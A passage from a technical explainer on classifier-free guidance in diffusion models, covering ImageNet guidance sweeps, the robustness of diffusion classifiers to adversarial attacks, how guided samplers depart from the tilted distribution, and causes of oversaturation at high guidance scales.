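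From this, Ho and Salimans concluded that the steps in CFG "do not resemble classifier gradients at all". That goes too far. *Generative diffusion models for lattice field theory* (2026) splits a learned score into a gradient $\nabla\Phi$ and a remainder $r$ with zero divergence. The training error then splits as well:

$$\lVert s-\nabla\log p\rVert^2=\lVert\nabla\Phi-\nabla\log p\rVert^2+\lVert r\rVert^2$$

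Any circular part adds to the error, so training pushes it toward zero. In a two-dimensional test, it was small but not zero. It could matter more in CFG, because the two predictions are often close and their errors may make up a large share of the difference between them.

Even then, a direction can raise a classifier's rating without being its exact gradient, as long as it points partly the same way. Zhao and Schwing (2025), in *Studying Classifier(-Free) Guidance From a Classifier-Centric Perspective*, found that classifier guidance and CFG both push samples away from decision boundaries, the regions where classes are hard to tell apart. So the two methods have similar effects, whether or not the learned difference is a gradient.

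### The ImageNet sweep

Ho and Salimans used the same architecture as Dhariwal and Nichol and varied $w$ from 0 to 4. They computed FID and Inception Score from 50,000 samples at each setting. The table shows results for 128-pixel ImageNet with 256 sampling steps.

| Guidance scale | FID | Inception Score |
|---|---|---|
| $w=0$ | 7.27 | 82.45 |
| $w=0.1$ | 4.53 | 106.12 |
| $w=0.3$ | 2.43 | 158.47 |
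| $w=0.5$ | 2.98 | 207.98 |
| $w=1$ | 7.86 | 297.98 |
| $w=2$ | 15.93 | 377.37 |
| $w=4$ | 21.53 | 421.03 |

A little guidance improved both Inception Score and FID. Beyond $w=0.3$, Inception Score kept rising while FID got worse. The paper describes FID as "monotonically decreasing" over this range, but its table shows FID increasing, so Ho and Salimans probably meant that performance on FID decreases. At $w=1$ FID was already worse than without guidance, and at $w=4$ it was almost three times the unguided value. The 64-pixel model followed the same pattern, with its best FID of 1.55 at $w=0.1$ and 26.22 at $w=4$.

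The best FID for classifier-free guidance (CFG) at 128 pixels was 2.43, which beat the 2.97 that Dhariwal and Nichol had reached with classifier guidance. But CFG runs the large diffusion network twice per step, while a guidance classifier can be much smaller. With 128 steps, which Ho and Salimans considered the fair comparison for speed, their best FID was 3.02, about the same as classifier guidance.

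### How well CFG answers the suspicion

Ho and Salimans had worried that classifier guidance resembled GAN training as well as adversarial attacks. A GAN's generator also learns from a classifier's gradients, and GANs were already known for good FID and Inception Scores. CFG produces the same trade-off between the two measures without computing a classifier's gradient with respect to an image, so these gains don't require classifier gradients.

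This makes it less likely that Dhariwal and Nichol's improvements came entirely from fooling Inception, but some still could have, because two methods can reach similar scores in different ways.

The sweep also doesn't show that strongly guided samples are better. The main evidence in their favor is Inception Score, which is higher when images are easy to classify. Guidance with the implicit classifier also pushes samples toward such images, and that classifier learned from the same ImageNet photographs as Inception. At $w=4$ the score was 421, well above the 332 that Santurkar and colleagues reported for real photographs, but FID got worse. The samples visibly lost variety, which would raise FID, and they had saturated colors. Ho and Salimans did not report precision, recall or human ratings, which could have helped separate lost variety from lost quality.

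*Towards a unified framework for guided diffusion models* later used Inception to rate 20 samples for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes at every guidance scale. CFG reduced the average of $1/p$, where $p$ is the probability Inception assigned to the requested class, although it did not raise $p$ in every sample. An image with a probability of 0.01 adds 100 to the sum, while one with a probability of 0.9 adds about 1.1. By this measure, guidance helps mostly by producing fewer images that Inception fails to recognize. If people fail to recognize those images too, this is a real improvement, but the experiment used only Inception to judge them.

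CFG removes the separate classifier but still uses an evaluator. *Are we really tilting?* (2026) treats classifier guidance and CFG as two cases of reward guidance that use different rewards, and describes such methods as often prone to reward hacking at higher guidance scales. In CFG, the reward is the implicit classifier's score, $\log p(x\mid y)-\log p(x)$. Whether CFG is less vulnerable than classifier guidance depends on how hard that implicit classifier is to fool.

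### Why a generative classifier may be harder to fool

*Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) explains how an ordinary classifier can do well in training without learning much about what an object looks like. If most photographs of cows have grass in the background, the classifier can label those photographs confidently from the grass alone. Their loss then flattens out, which leaves little training signal for learning the shape of a cow. A generative model's loss covers every pixel, so the model has to predict the horns and legs even when the grass is enough to predict the label.

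A diffusion model can serve as a classifier without any extra training. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model*, add noise to an image, have the network estimate that noise once for each possible label, and favor the label with the smallest error:

$$p(y\mid x)=\frac{\exp\!\big(-\mathbb{E}_{t,\varepsilon}\lVert\varepsilon_\theta(x_t,t,y)-\varepsilon\rVert^2\big)}{\sum_{k}\exp\!\big(-\mathbb{E}_{t,\varepsilon}\lVert\varepsilon_\theta(x_t,t,k)-\varepsilon\rVert^2\big)}$$

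The classifier averages the denoising error over all noise levels, and this average serves as a proxy for the negative log likelihood of the whole image under each label. To change the predicted label, an attacker has to make the average error lower under the wrong label than under the right one. A faint pattern that disappears under heavy noise has little effect on the error at most noise levels.

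*Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers* (2023) tested which features such classifiers use. The test pictures combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a dog with the texture of clocks. Imagen, Google's text-to-image diffusion model, classified them by shape rather than texture 99% of the time, compared with 93% for Stable Diffusion and an average of 96% for people. If a classifier relies on shape, raising its rating should more often require changing the shape, which people would notice. But these models learned from captioned images, so an ImageNet model trained on class labels may behave differently.

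The protection is also weaker in CFG than the argument about whole images suggests. CFG uses a ratio of densities, so anything that makes an image equally improbable with and without the label cancels out. In theory, the tilted distribution for CFG is

$$p(x\mid y)\left(\frac{p(x\mid y)}{p(x)}\right)^{w}$$

Only the first factor penalizes static or a missing leg when the flaw is equally unlikely with or without the conditioning, and a larger $w$ does not strengthen that penalty.

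### Attacks on diffusion classifiers

Early tests of generative classifiers gave mixed results. *Are Generative Classifiers More Robust to Adversarial Attacks?* (2018) started from the conjecture that adversarial examples lie off the surface of realistic images, where a generative model should assign them low probability. Its classifiers resisted attacks better than ordinary ones on handwritten digits and a two-class photograph task. In *Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models* (2019), Fetaya, Jacobsen and colleagues also trained robust models for digits, but the robustness broke down completely on CIFAR-10. They proved that even a nearly optimal generative classifier cannot guarantee detection of adversarial inputs. The classifier in *Score-Based Generative Classifiers* (2021) then reached the best accuracy of any generative classifier on CIFAR-10, but adversarial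 changes still fooled it.

Chen and colleagues got much better results in 2024. Their full method, the Robust Diffusion Classifier, first purifies the image by likelihood maximization, which takes five gradient steps to make the image more probable under the unconditional model and changes each pixel value by at most 8/255. The diffusion classifier then labels the purified image. The table shows accuracy on 512 CIFAR-10 images, under the same two attack limits that Ganz and colleagues used.

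| Method | No attack | 8/255 per value | Total length 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier score-based classifier | 95.04% | 0% | 0% |
| Adversarial training, per value | 93.36% | 70.90% | 69.73% |
| Adversarial training, total length | 95.90% | 53.32% | 84.77% |
| Diffusion classifier alone | 93.55% | 35.94% | 76.95% |
| Purification and an ordinary classifier | 87.89% | 71.68% | 75.00% |
| Purification and the diffusion classifier | 89.85% | 75.67% | 82.03% |

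The full method scored 75.67%, almost five points above the best adversarially trained network in the comparison. But CFG has no purification step, so the diffusion classifier's 35.94% on its own is more relevant to guidance. That is close to the 37.6% that Ganz and colleagues measured for an adversarially trained ResNet-18, although the networks and test images differ. The diffusion model reached its score without training on attacked images.

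Chen and colleagues also calculated that an ideal diffusion model would have 100% accuracy under attack. Their ideal model has the lowest possible loss on both the training and test images, so it is already fitted to every test photograph. The calculation shows that the weakness comes from errors in the learned model, but it doesn't predict how robust a better model would be on new photographs.

Robustness also depended on averaging over many noise levels. When Chen and colleagues used far fewer levels, accuracy on unaltered images hardly fell, but accuracy under attack dropped considerably. Each CFG step uses the prediction at a single noise level, so it may lack some of the protection that averaging provides.

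Later attacks cast doubt on the 75.67% figure. Exact gradients through the purification step take a lot of computation, so Chen and colleagues mostly attacked with an approximation that ignores how purification changes the gradient. *DiffHammer* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) tested the same purification step followed by an ordinary classifier, a combination for which Chen and colleagues had reported 71.68% accuracy. Accuracy was 55.27% under the approximate attack, 17.99% with full gradients, and 16.15% under the paper's own attack. When an image counted as correctly classified only if it survived ten attempts, accuracy was 8.01%.

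DiffHammer, an attack by Wang and colleagues, exploits the randomness in purification. Different random runs can have different weaknesses, and their gradients partly cancel when averaged. DiffHammer finds runs that share a weakness and weights their gradients more heavily.

Wang and colleagues did not attack the diffusion classifier itself, but the full method's result of 75.67% relied on the approximation that failed in their tests. Chen and colleagues had checked the approximation against exact gradients and found nearly the same accuracy, but only with one purification step instead of five. The 75.67% is therefore probably too high. The diffusion classifier's 35.94% is more reliable because the attack could use the classifier's gradients directly. Further testing is difficult because the full method needs around a thousand network passes per image, according to *ADBM* (2024).

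In *DiffBreak*, Kassis, Hengartner and Yu examined diffusion-based purification more broadly, and their strongest attacks reduced its robustness to around zero. They argue that an attack through the purifier exploits errors in the score network and steers the network toward images that the classifier gets wrong. They did not test diffusion classifiers either, but CFG depends on the same kind of learned score.

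A mathematical guarantee covers every possible change to an image up to a given length, so it doesn't depend on how strong the tested attacks are. In *Diffusion Models are Certifiably Robust Classifiers*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2024) proved a limit on how fast a diffusion classifier's probabilities can change. For the unmodified classifier, this guaranteed the label only up to an average length of 0.156. They then adapted the classifier to noisy images and took a vote over many noisy copies, as in randomized smoothing. This guaranteed the correct label for 82.2% of CIFAR-10 images at length 0.25, 70.7% at 0.5 and 54.5% at 0.75. The implicit classifier in CFG also works on noisy images, but guidance doesn't take such a vote at each step.

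### From small changes to strong guidance

All these tests start with a real photograph and allow only a small change, whereas guidance starts with noise and can move the sample far from any photograph. A classifier that is robust to every small change to a photograph can still give high ratings to strange images.

If the densities were exact, the implicit classifier's ratio $p(x\mid y)/p(x)$ would be bounded. With 1,000 equally common classes, $p(x)$ is the average of the class densities, so the ratio cannot exceed 1,000, which it reaches when the label's probability is 1. Ho and Salimans point out that one could compute the unconditional score from the conditional ones instead of learning it, but this would take 1,000 network passes per step. The learned conditional and unconditional predictions do not have to satisfy this averaging relation. Their difference can therefore keep pushing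 in the same direction after the image already shows the class, whereas an exact classifier's gradient vanishes as its probability approaches 1.

A large guidance scale multiplies errors in the score. *Angle Domain Guidance* (2025) describes a 2024 analysis by Chidambaram and colleagues of CFG on simple one-dimensional distributions with two classes. Even a small score error could send samples far outside the target distribution at a large enough guidance scale. Strong guidance can therefore damage samples even without a separate classifier.

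## What distribution a guidance scale produces

Researchers usually justify guidance as a way to sample the tilted distribution. No other distribution that stays equally close to the generator has a higher average rating from the evaluator. But guided sampling generally does not produce the tilted distribution, even when every network is perfect. Some of the damage at high guidance scales may therefore come from the sampler rather than from mistakes in the evaluator.

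### The highest rating for a given distance

KL divergence measures how far a distribution $q$ has moved from the generator's distribution $p$:

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\left[\log\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\right]$$

It is zero only when $q$ and $p$ are identical, and it grows when $q$ often produces images that $p$ rarely would. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

Let $r(x)$ be the reward and $Z_w$ the constant that makes the tilt's probabilities add up to 1, so that $p_w(x)=p(x)\,e^{w\,r(x)}/Z_w$. Substituting this into the definition gives, for any $q$,

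$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p_w)=\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)-w\,\mathbb{E}_q[r]+\log Z_w$$

The left side is never negative, so

$$\mathbb{E}_q[r]\le\frac{\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)+\log Z_w}{w}$$

Only the tilt reaches equality, so any other distribution with the same or a smaller KL divergence from the generator has a lower average reward. Metzer, Elad and colleagues (2026) apply this standard inequality to CFG in *Perception–Alignment Tradeoff in CFG Based Sampling*, with $p$ as the conditional generator and $r$ as the implicit classifier's score, $\log p(x\mid y)-\log p(x)$.

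Training a generator on a reward model with a KL penalty has the same optimum. The training objective is $\mathbb{E}_q[r]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$, where $\beta$ sets the penalty's strength. By the identity above, this equals $\beta\log Z_w-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p_w)$ with $w=1/\beta$, which is largest when $q$ is the tilt. A penalty of $\beta=0.1$ and a guidance scale of 10 therefore have the same target distribution. Fine-tuning retrains the network to approximate it, while guidance steers the samples.

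If the evaluator is flawed, the optimal distribution can be poor. In the three-image corgi example, the tilted distribution at $w=10$ put almost all its probability on the fur texture. That distribution is about 4.3 nats from the generator, and no other distribution within that distance has a higher average log rating.

### Noising and tilting in the wrong order

A diffusion sampler works because, at each noise level, it follows the score of the target distribution with that much noise added. To sample the tilted distribution, it would need the score of that distribution with noise added. Guidance instead tilts the conditional and unconditional distributions after noise has been added to them. *Classifier-Free Guidance is a Predictor-Corrector* (Bradley and Nakkiran, 2024) proves with a simple Gaussian example that the two orders give different results.

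In their example an "image" is a single number $x$. The conditional distribution is a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and the unconditional one has mean 0 and variance 2. The tilt is then

$$p_w(x)\propto e^{-(1+w)x^2/2}\;e^{\,w x^2/4}=e^{-(2+w)x^2/4}$$

which is a Gaussian with variance $2/(2+w)$. Now add noise of variance $t$. Tilting first and then adding noise gives a variance of

$$\frac{2}{2+w}+t$$

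while adding noise first and then tilting gives

$$\frac{(1+t)(2+t)}{2+w+t}$$

At $w=2$ and $t=1$ these are 1.5 and 1.2. The second variance is smaller at every positive noise level. The score of a zero-mean Gaussian is $-x$ divided by its variance, so guidance pulls samples toward zero too strongly throughout sampling.

For a deterministic sampler, the accumulated effect has an exact formula. As the noise variance $t$ falls, the sample follows

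$$\frac{dx}{dt}=\frac{x}{2}\left(\frac{1+w}{1+t}-\frac{w}{2+t}\right)$$

and the solution is

$$x(t)^2\propto(1+t)\left(\frac{1+t}{2+t}\right)^{w}$$

The factor $1+t$ shrinks as noise is removed, as it would without guidance. The other factor, which comes from guidance, is almost 1 under heavy noise and falls to $2^{-w}$ at $t=0$, so the final variance is $2^{-w}$. Increasing $w$ by 1 halves this variance, whereas the variance of the tilt falls only roughly in proportion to $1/w$.

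A stochastic sampler, which adds fresh noise at every step, ends with a variance of $(2-2^{-2w})/(1+2w)$. In the table below, the gain is the increase in the implicit classifier's average score over unguided conditional sampling. For a variance of $v$, the gain is $(1-v)/4$ and the KL divergence from the conditional distribution is $\tfrac12(v-1-\ln v)$.

| Scale | Distribution | Variance | Gain | KL cost | Scale at which the tilt has this variance |
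|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $w=2$ | Tilt | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.097 | 2 |
| $w=2$ | Stochastic sampler | 0.388 | 0.153 | 0.168 | 3.2 |
| $w=2$ | Deterministic sampler | 0.25 | 0.188 | 0.318 | 6 |
| $w=6.5$ | Tilt | 0.235 | 0.191 | 0.341 | 6.5 |
| $w=6.5$ | Stochastic sampler | 0.143 | 0.214 | 0.544 | 12 |
| $w=6.5$ | Deterministic sampler | 0.011 | 0.247 | 1.758 | 179 |

Both samplers overshoot. At $w=6.5$ the deterministic one costs about five times as many nats as the tilt, and its output is the tilt for a scale of about 179. (The text of Bradley and Nakkiran's paper gives the stochastic sampler about twice the variance of the tilt at large scales, but its formulas give about half.)

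In this example, every zero-mean Gaussian with a variance below 1 is the tilt for some scale, so the samplers still produce a tilt, but for the wrong scale. This is specific to the example. Bradley and Nakkiran also tried two well-separated clusters, where the tilt is practically identical to the conditional distribution. Both samplers shifted the mean, and the deterministic one also produced a lopsided distribution.

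Jiang and Ma (2026), in *Analytic Distribution of Classifier-Free Guidance for Schedule Design*, derived what deterministic CFG samples in general. For perfect networks it is the tilt multiplied by a correction:

$$p_w(x)\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{w(1+w)}{2}\int g^2(s)\,\big\lVert\nabla\log p_s(X_s\mid y)-\nabla\log p_s(X_s)\big\rVert^2ds\right)$$

up to a constant. Here $X_s$ is the path that leads to the image $x$, and $g^2(s)$ is the rate at which the forward process adds noise. The correction makes an image less likely if the conditional and unconditional scores disagreed strongly along its path. In the Gaussian example it accounts exactly for the difference between $2/(2+w)$ and $2^{-w}$. It has no effect at $w=0$, or when the disagreement is the same everywhere, because a constant factor disappears when the probabilities are rescaled. Samplers that carry many weighted candidates in parallel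 can compensate for such corrections and approach the tilt itself.

### A predictor and a corrector

The stochastic sampler has a simpler description. Bradley and Nakkiran showed that, in the limit of very short steps, each step of stochastic CFG at scale $w$ consists of two moves:

1. A predictor takes one deterministic denoising step toward the conditional distribution, with no guidance.
2. A corrector takes one step of Langevin dynamics toward the tilted noisy distribution at scale $2w$.

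Each step of Langevin dynamics moves a sample slightly along a score and adds a little noise. Enough steps at a fixed noise level produce a sample from the distribution with that score.

The scale doubles because the predictor and corrector have equal weight and only the corrector applies guidance. If $s_c$ is the conditional score and $s_u$ is the unconditional score, the predictor contributes $s_c$ and the corrector contributes $s_c+2w(s_c-s_u)$. Their average is $s_c+w(s_c-s_u)$, the CFG score.

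A single Langevin step doesn't bring the sample fully to the corrector's target. In the Gaussian example, the target without noise has a variance of $1/(1+w)$, or 0.333 at $w=2$ and 0.133 at $w=6.5$. The sampler ended slightly above these values, at 0.388 and 0.143.

Bradley and Nakkiran also separated the two moves in Stable Diffusion XL. More Langevin steps per denoising step tended to improve image quality, while a higher scale tended to improve the match to the prompt. With enough Langevin steps, unguided conditional samples were sometimes good too. They used these images to check the theory and did not measure quality. If the pattern holds, some of the apparent benefit of following the evaluator may come from extra correction steps, which would help without any evaluator.

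The predictor-corrector account covers only stochastic samplers, although deterministic ones are more common in practice. The two kinds seem to behave similarly on real images, despite the large gap between them in the Gaussian example. Bradley and Nakkiran did not explain this similarity, but in a test with three clusters, the gap narrowed when the clusters overlapped more.

### To the edge of the class

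Guidance can change samples even when the evaluator rates them all the same. Chidambaram, Gatmiry and colleagues (2024), in *What does guidance do?*, considered two classes that occupy separate regions. A perfect classifier gives every image in the requested class a probability of 1, and 1 raised to any power is still 1, so the tilted distribution is the same at every scale. In their simulation, however, higher scales pushed samples to the edge of the class's region farthest from the other class.

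Guidance pushes the sample during the noisy stages, when the regions of the two classes overlap. The implicit classifier is uncertain there, and its gradient points away from the other class. The gradient vanishes once the classes separate, but by then guidance has already moved the sample.

For two classes on separate intervals of a line, Chidambaram and colleagues proved that strongly guided samples almost always land near the outer edge of their class's interval. The distance to that edge is at most proportional to $1/\sqrt{\ln w}$, where $w$ is the guidance scale. This bound shrinks slowly, so halving its value at $w=10$ would take $w=10{,}000$.

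Gaussian classes have no edge where guided samples would stop. If the classes have means of 1 and −1 and a variance of 1, a sample guided toward the first class almost always exceeds $\sqrt w$ once $w$ is large enough. The tilted distribution moves outward far more slowly. At $w=100$ it peaks near 2.5, while $\sqrt w$ is 10.

These results assume perfect scores. Chidambaram and colleagues also explain why small score errors do so much damage at high scales. When the classes occupy separate intervals, strongly guided paths swing beyond the edge of the class before returning. Noisy data are sparse in that outer region, so errors there barely affect the training loss, but they can prevent the path from returning. In the case they constructed, for any nonzero average error $\epsilon$, this happens once $w$ exceeds $\sqrt{\log\log(1/\epsilon)}$, up to constants and slower-growing factors. Reducing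 $\epsilon$ from $10^{-2}$ to $10^{-8}$ would raise that threshold by only about 40%. This is a worst case, since the proof puts the errors where they do the most harm.

Moderate guidance can also help when the learned scores have errors. Bradley and Nakkiran trained a small network on a class of twelve clusters, one of them ten times as probable as each of the others. The network learned the score accurately near the dominant cluster and less accurately elsewhere. At $w=2$, samples drawn with the learned scores and samples drawn with exact scores both concentrated around that cluster, and the gap between the two sets narrowed. So guidance may improve pictures partly by keeping samples where the diffusion model is reliable. This would reduce variety, but the improvement wouldn't require the evaluator to measure quality correctly.

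*Angle Domain Guidance* proves that samples also move outward in mixtures with many classes and dimensions, but only for classes whose mean is a corner of the convex hull of all the class means. For a class in the middle, the influences of neighboring classes can cancel. Such classes may be rare in image models, because if 1,000 class means are in general position in a space of at least 999 dimensions, every one of them is a corner.

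### Guidance on words

The same mismatch appears without Gaussian noise. A masked diffusion model generates text or other discrete data by starting with every position hidden and revealing one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. *What Exactly Does Guidance Do in Masked Discrete Diffusion Models* (He, Rojas and Tao, 2025) solves this process exactly for very short sequences, assuming perfect networks. Guidance samples exactly from the tilted distribution when the sequence has one token, but generally not when it has two.

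Suppose a model generates only four phrases, each with a probability of 25%. "Hot dog" and "veggie burger" belong to the class food, while "hot bath" and "guard dog" do not. A complete phrase determines the class, so the tilt for food gives each food phrase a probability of 50% at every scale.

But the sampler chooses the first word before the second. Neither "hot" nor "dog" alone determines the class, while either "veggie" or "burger" does. Guidance therefore favors "veggie burger", by odds of $2^w$ to 1 under He and colleagues' formula. "Hot dog" appears 20% of the time at $w=2$ and about 1% of the time at $w=6.5$, although a perfect evaluator rates the two phrases equally.

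This is the discrete counterpart of the push to the edge. In both cases, guidance favors samples that looked typical of the class while they were still incomplete. He and colleagues found more generally that guidance moves probability away from what a class shares with other classes. Strong guidance also concentrates the changes into a shorter part of sampling, which they suspect makes the usual step-by-step approximations less accurate.

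### When the distortion shrinks

The simplest examples have one or two dimensions, while images have thousands. Pavasovic, Verbeek and colleagues (2025) found in *Understanding Classifier-Free Guidance* that the distortion can vanish as the number of dimensions $d$ grows. They studied two Gaussian clusters separated by a distance proportional to $\sqrt d$.

Early in sampling, a noisy point could still go to either cluster. After a fairly sharp transition, it belongs to one of them. The unconditional score is a weighted average of the two class scores, and after the transition it equals the score of the point's class, so the CFG term disappears. Guidance therefore speeds up the choice of class but hardly affects what happens afterward. With infinitely many dimensions, the final distribution is exactly the conditional one at every guidance scale.

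In a finite number of dimensions $d$, the mean overshoots by a relative amount of order $1/\sqrt d$, and the variance is slightly too small. Pavasovic and colleagues simulated 10,000 paths at scales up to $w=15$. The overshoot was obvious in two dimensions and practically absent in 200.

The separation between the classes matters here, not the number of dimensions as such. If every coordinate independently follows Bradley and Nakkiran's example, CFG acts on each one exactly as it would in one dimension, and the KL divergences add up. With 200 coordinates at $w=2$, the KL divergence is about 19 nats for the tilt and about 64 for the deterministic sampler.

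Pavasovic and colleagues also compared the conditional and unconditional scores in several image models. The difference first grew during sampling and later declined, as in their theory, but it need not have disappeared completely. In practice, guidance reduces variety, so it must change the conditional distribution. Real image models are evidently some distance from the infinite-dimensional limit.

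### The price of a higher rating

How much does a higher rating cost in practice? Metzer and colleagues answered this first for the tilt. Let $A$ be the gain in the average rating and $C$ the KL cost, both relative to the unguided conditional generator. For the tilt, $C=w\,\mathbb{E}_{p_w}[r]-\log Z_w$, and the derivative of $\log Z_w$ with respect to $w$ is $\mathbb{E}_{p_w}[r]$. Differentiating $C$ therefore leaves

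$$\frac{dC}{dA}=w$$

At scale $w$, each additional unit of rating requires $w$ more nats of KL divergence. Plotting the gain in rating against the divergence for all scales gives the ideal frontier, and no sampler, guidance rule or fine-tuned model can get beyond it. Along the frontier, each additional unit of rating always requires more divergence than the one before.

In the Gaussian example, raising the scale of the tilt from 2 to 6.5 increases the gain by 0.066 and the KL divergence by about 0.24 nats, or 3.7 nats per unit of gain. The deterministic sampler at $w=6.5$ has a gain 0.056 higher than the tilt's, but its KL divergence is 1.42 nats higher, or about 25 nats per unit of gain. The gain cannot exceed 0.25, however large the KL divergence.

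For real models, Metzer and colleagues estimated the frontier by running Langevin dynamics toward the tilt at each noise level and adding up how much the conditional and unconditional denoisers disagreed. They then used the same two denoisers to measure the gain and cost of stochastic CFG. For pictures of zebras from the ImageNet model DiT, CFG's cost was above the frontier at every scale they tested. A sampler that produces the tilt for a different scale is still on the frontier, so CFG did more than apply the wrong strength, which was its only error in the Gaussian example. They showed one way this can happen in a one-dimensional mixture, where the sampler kept some of its samples in a cluster that the tilt removes.

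The tradeoff also depended on the request. It was small when DiT made goldfish more goldfish-like but much larger for a coral reef, where the model added more corals. With Stable Diffusion, the tradeoff was smaller when strengthening unusual prompts such as "a dog in space" than when strengthening "a dog".

The loss of variety follows from the same two quantities. Metzer and colleagues define lost coverage as the increase in KL divergence from the unconditional distribution, which equals $A+C$ for the tilt. Across 100 ImageNet classes, they compared lost coverage with the drop in the Vendi score, which measures how varied a set of images is. The rank correlation was 0.75 to 0.79 for the tilt but 0.46 to 0.53 for the actual sampler. In FLUX.2, a recent family of text-to-image models, different prompts lost variety at different rates. By $w=5.25$, every image of a corgi in space showed it riding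 a bicycle in the same pose in front of a galaxy, whereas images of houses still showed different buildings at more than twice that scale.

The theory assumes exact denoisers, which trained networks only approximate. The gap was also measured only for stochastic samplers, because the method for estimating a sampler's KL term doesn't work for deterministic ones. The bigger limitation is that the implicit classifier supplies the ratings. Metzer and colleagues call the gain "alignment" and the KL term "perception cost", but neither is based on human judgments. A sampler could move closer to the frontier by fitting the classifier's mistakes more efficiently. An unguided generator also produces many poor images, so moving away from its distribution can improve the images even though it raises the KL term.

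### Which images become more common

In *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance*, Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues (2026) asked which images dominate as variety falls. They noted that unconditional models tend to produce poor images and so probably capture less detail than conditional ones. They therefore modeled the unconditional distribution as a single Gaussian, and the conditional distribution as a mixture of clusters that have the same shape as that Gaussian and are equally far from its center.

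If the class has only one cluster, the two scores differ by the same amount everywhere, and guidance samples the tilted distribution exactly. Guidance moves the cluster to $1+w$ times its original distance from the center and does not change its shape.

With several clusters, guidance has two effects. It moves every cluster outward by the factor $1+w$, which exaggerates the features that distinguish it. It would also enlarge the clusters if the sampler started from noise with $1+w$ times the usual variance. But the sampler starts from ordinary noise, which covers mainly the central part of that wider range. As a result, samples concentrate around the image that the sampler would produce from no noise at all, an array of zeros. Compared with the enlarged clusters, an image that starts from noise $z$ has its probability reduced by the factor

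$$\exp\left(-\frac{w}{2(1+w)}\,\lVert z\rVert^2\right)$$

where the length of $z$ is measured relative to the usual noise. The fraction never exceeds one half, so the concentration has a limit. In Bradley and Nakkiran's example, by contrast, the variance goes all the way to zero.

To test this, Pfrommer and colleagues chose prompts for which a FLUX model without guidance produces two versions of a picture about equally often, such as an animal facing left or right. The theory predicts that guidance favors the version the model generates from zero starting noise. Starting from exactly zero noise gave damaged pictures for some prompts and models, so they used noise with its coarse structure removed instead. They generated pictures from 512 starting noises at each guidance scale and had a vision-language model classify them. The predicted version became more common as the scale rose, but the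 other version did not disappear.

An animal facing left fits the prompt as well as one facing right, so a better match to the prompt probably doesn't explain why guidance favored one direction. The implicit classifier may still have scored that direction slightly higher, in which case the tilted distribution would favor it too. The experiment did not compare the samples with the tilted distribution, so it does not show how much of the lost variety came from the evaluator and how much from the sampler.

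## Saturation and other artifacts at high guidance scales

As the guidance scale rises, images first become sharper and then develop artifacts. *Applying Guidance in a Limited Interval Improves Sample and Distribution Quality* (Kynkäänniemi, Aittala and colleagues, 2024) shows that Stable Diffusion XL produces varied but fuzzy pictures at low scales. At higher scales the details are crisp, but the colors become unnaturally saturated and the compositions converge on a few templates for each prompt. *Eliminating Oversaturation and Artifacts of High Guidance Scales in Diffusion Models* (Sadat, Hilliges and Weber, 2024) also reports excess contrast, inconsistent objects and misspelled lettering.

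Any of three faults could produce garish or stereotyped images at high guidance scales. The evaluator may be wrong and rate such images too highly. Guidance may push the predicted image outside the range of values the network was trained on. Or the networks may be accurate, but guidance may concentrate the samples on too few images.

These explanations imply different results. If out-of-range values cause the damage, keeping the network's predictions in range should prevent it even at the same guidance scale. If narrowing is the cause, the damage should appear even with exact networks, which have no errors to exploit. If the evaluator is the cause, repairing the damage should lower the evaluator's rating, because the damage raised it.

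### Predicted pixels out of range

The training images for Imagen have pixel values between −1 and 1. Saharia, Chan and colleagues (2022), in *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding*, found that large guidance scales push the predicted clean image beyond these bounds. CFG extrapolates predictions of the clean image just as it does predictions of the noise:

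$$\tilde x_0=\hat x_0(x_t,y)+w\big(\hat x_0(x_t,y)-\hat x_0(x_t,\varnothing)\big)$$

If the network predicts a pixel value of 0.8 with the prompt and 0.6 without it, the guided value at $w=4$ is 1.6. The sampler mixes this value into the next noisy image, so the network's next input is unlike its training data, and the error can grow from step to step. Saharia and colleagues observed unnatural images and sometimes complete divergence.

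Static thresholding clips every predicted value to the range from −1 to 1 at each step. It prevents blank images, but many pixels end up exactly at the limits, which gives flat patches of extreme color. Dynamic thresholding instead rescales the whole prediction:

1. Compute the guided prediction of the clean image.
2. Take the absolute values of all its pixels and find a chosen high percentile, $s$.
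3. If $s$ is greater than 1, clip the prediction to the range from $-s$ to $s$ and divide it by $s$.
4. Continue sampling with the result.

For $s=1.6$, the two methods treat some example values as follows.

| Predicted value | Static thresholding | Dynamic thresholding |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.25 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| 1.2 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 1.6 | 1 | 1 |
| 2.0 | 1 | 1 |

Static thresholding makes the last three values identical, while dynamic thresholding keeps 1.2 distinct from 1.6 and moves most pixels away from the limits. Over guidance scales from 0 to 9, Saharia and colleagues found that dynamic thresholding gave clearly better CLIP scores than static thresholding and comparable or better FID. Both methods leave the implicit classifier unchanged, so the improvement suggests that the range of the predictions is one cause of the damage.

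Lou and Ermon (2023), in *Reflected Diffusion Models*, tested this cause more directly by changing the training. In their forward process, a pixel value that reaches the edge of the allowed range bounces back, so noisy images stay in range during both training and sampling. They proved that thresholding also simulates a bouncing process in the limit of short steps, but it uses a network trained for the ordinary process.

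On 64-pixel ImageNet, about half the samples from a standard model without thresholding diverged at a guidance scale of only 1. At a scale of 15, the standard model with thresholding produced oversaturated images, while the reflected model's images kept their fidelity. Dynamic thresholding did no better than static thresholding here. The comparison at high scales supports the mismatch as a cause of saturation, but it is based on sample images without measurements, and retraining also changes the implicit classifier.

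Hard pixel limits can't fully explain the saturation. Stable Diffusion works on a compressed image representation that has no such limits, and Lou and Ermon note that models of this kind don't need thresholding. The colors these models produce still become saturated at high guidance scales.

### The part of the update that adds contrast

Sadat and colleagues developed a repair that also works on compressed representations. Let $D$ be the conditional prediction of the clean image and $\Delta$ the conditional prediction minus the unconditional one, so that CFG gives $D+w\Delta$. They split $\Delta$ into a part parallel to $D$ and a part orthogonal to it:

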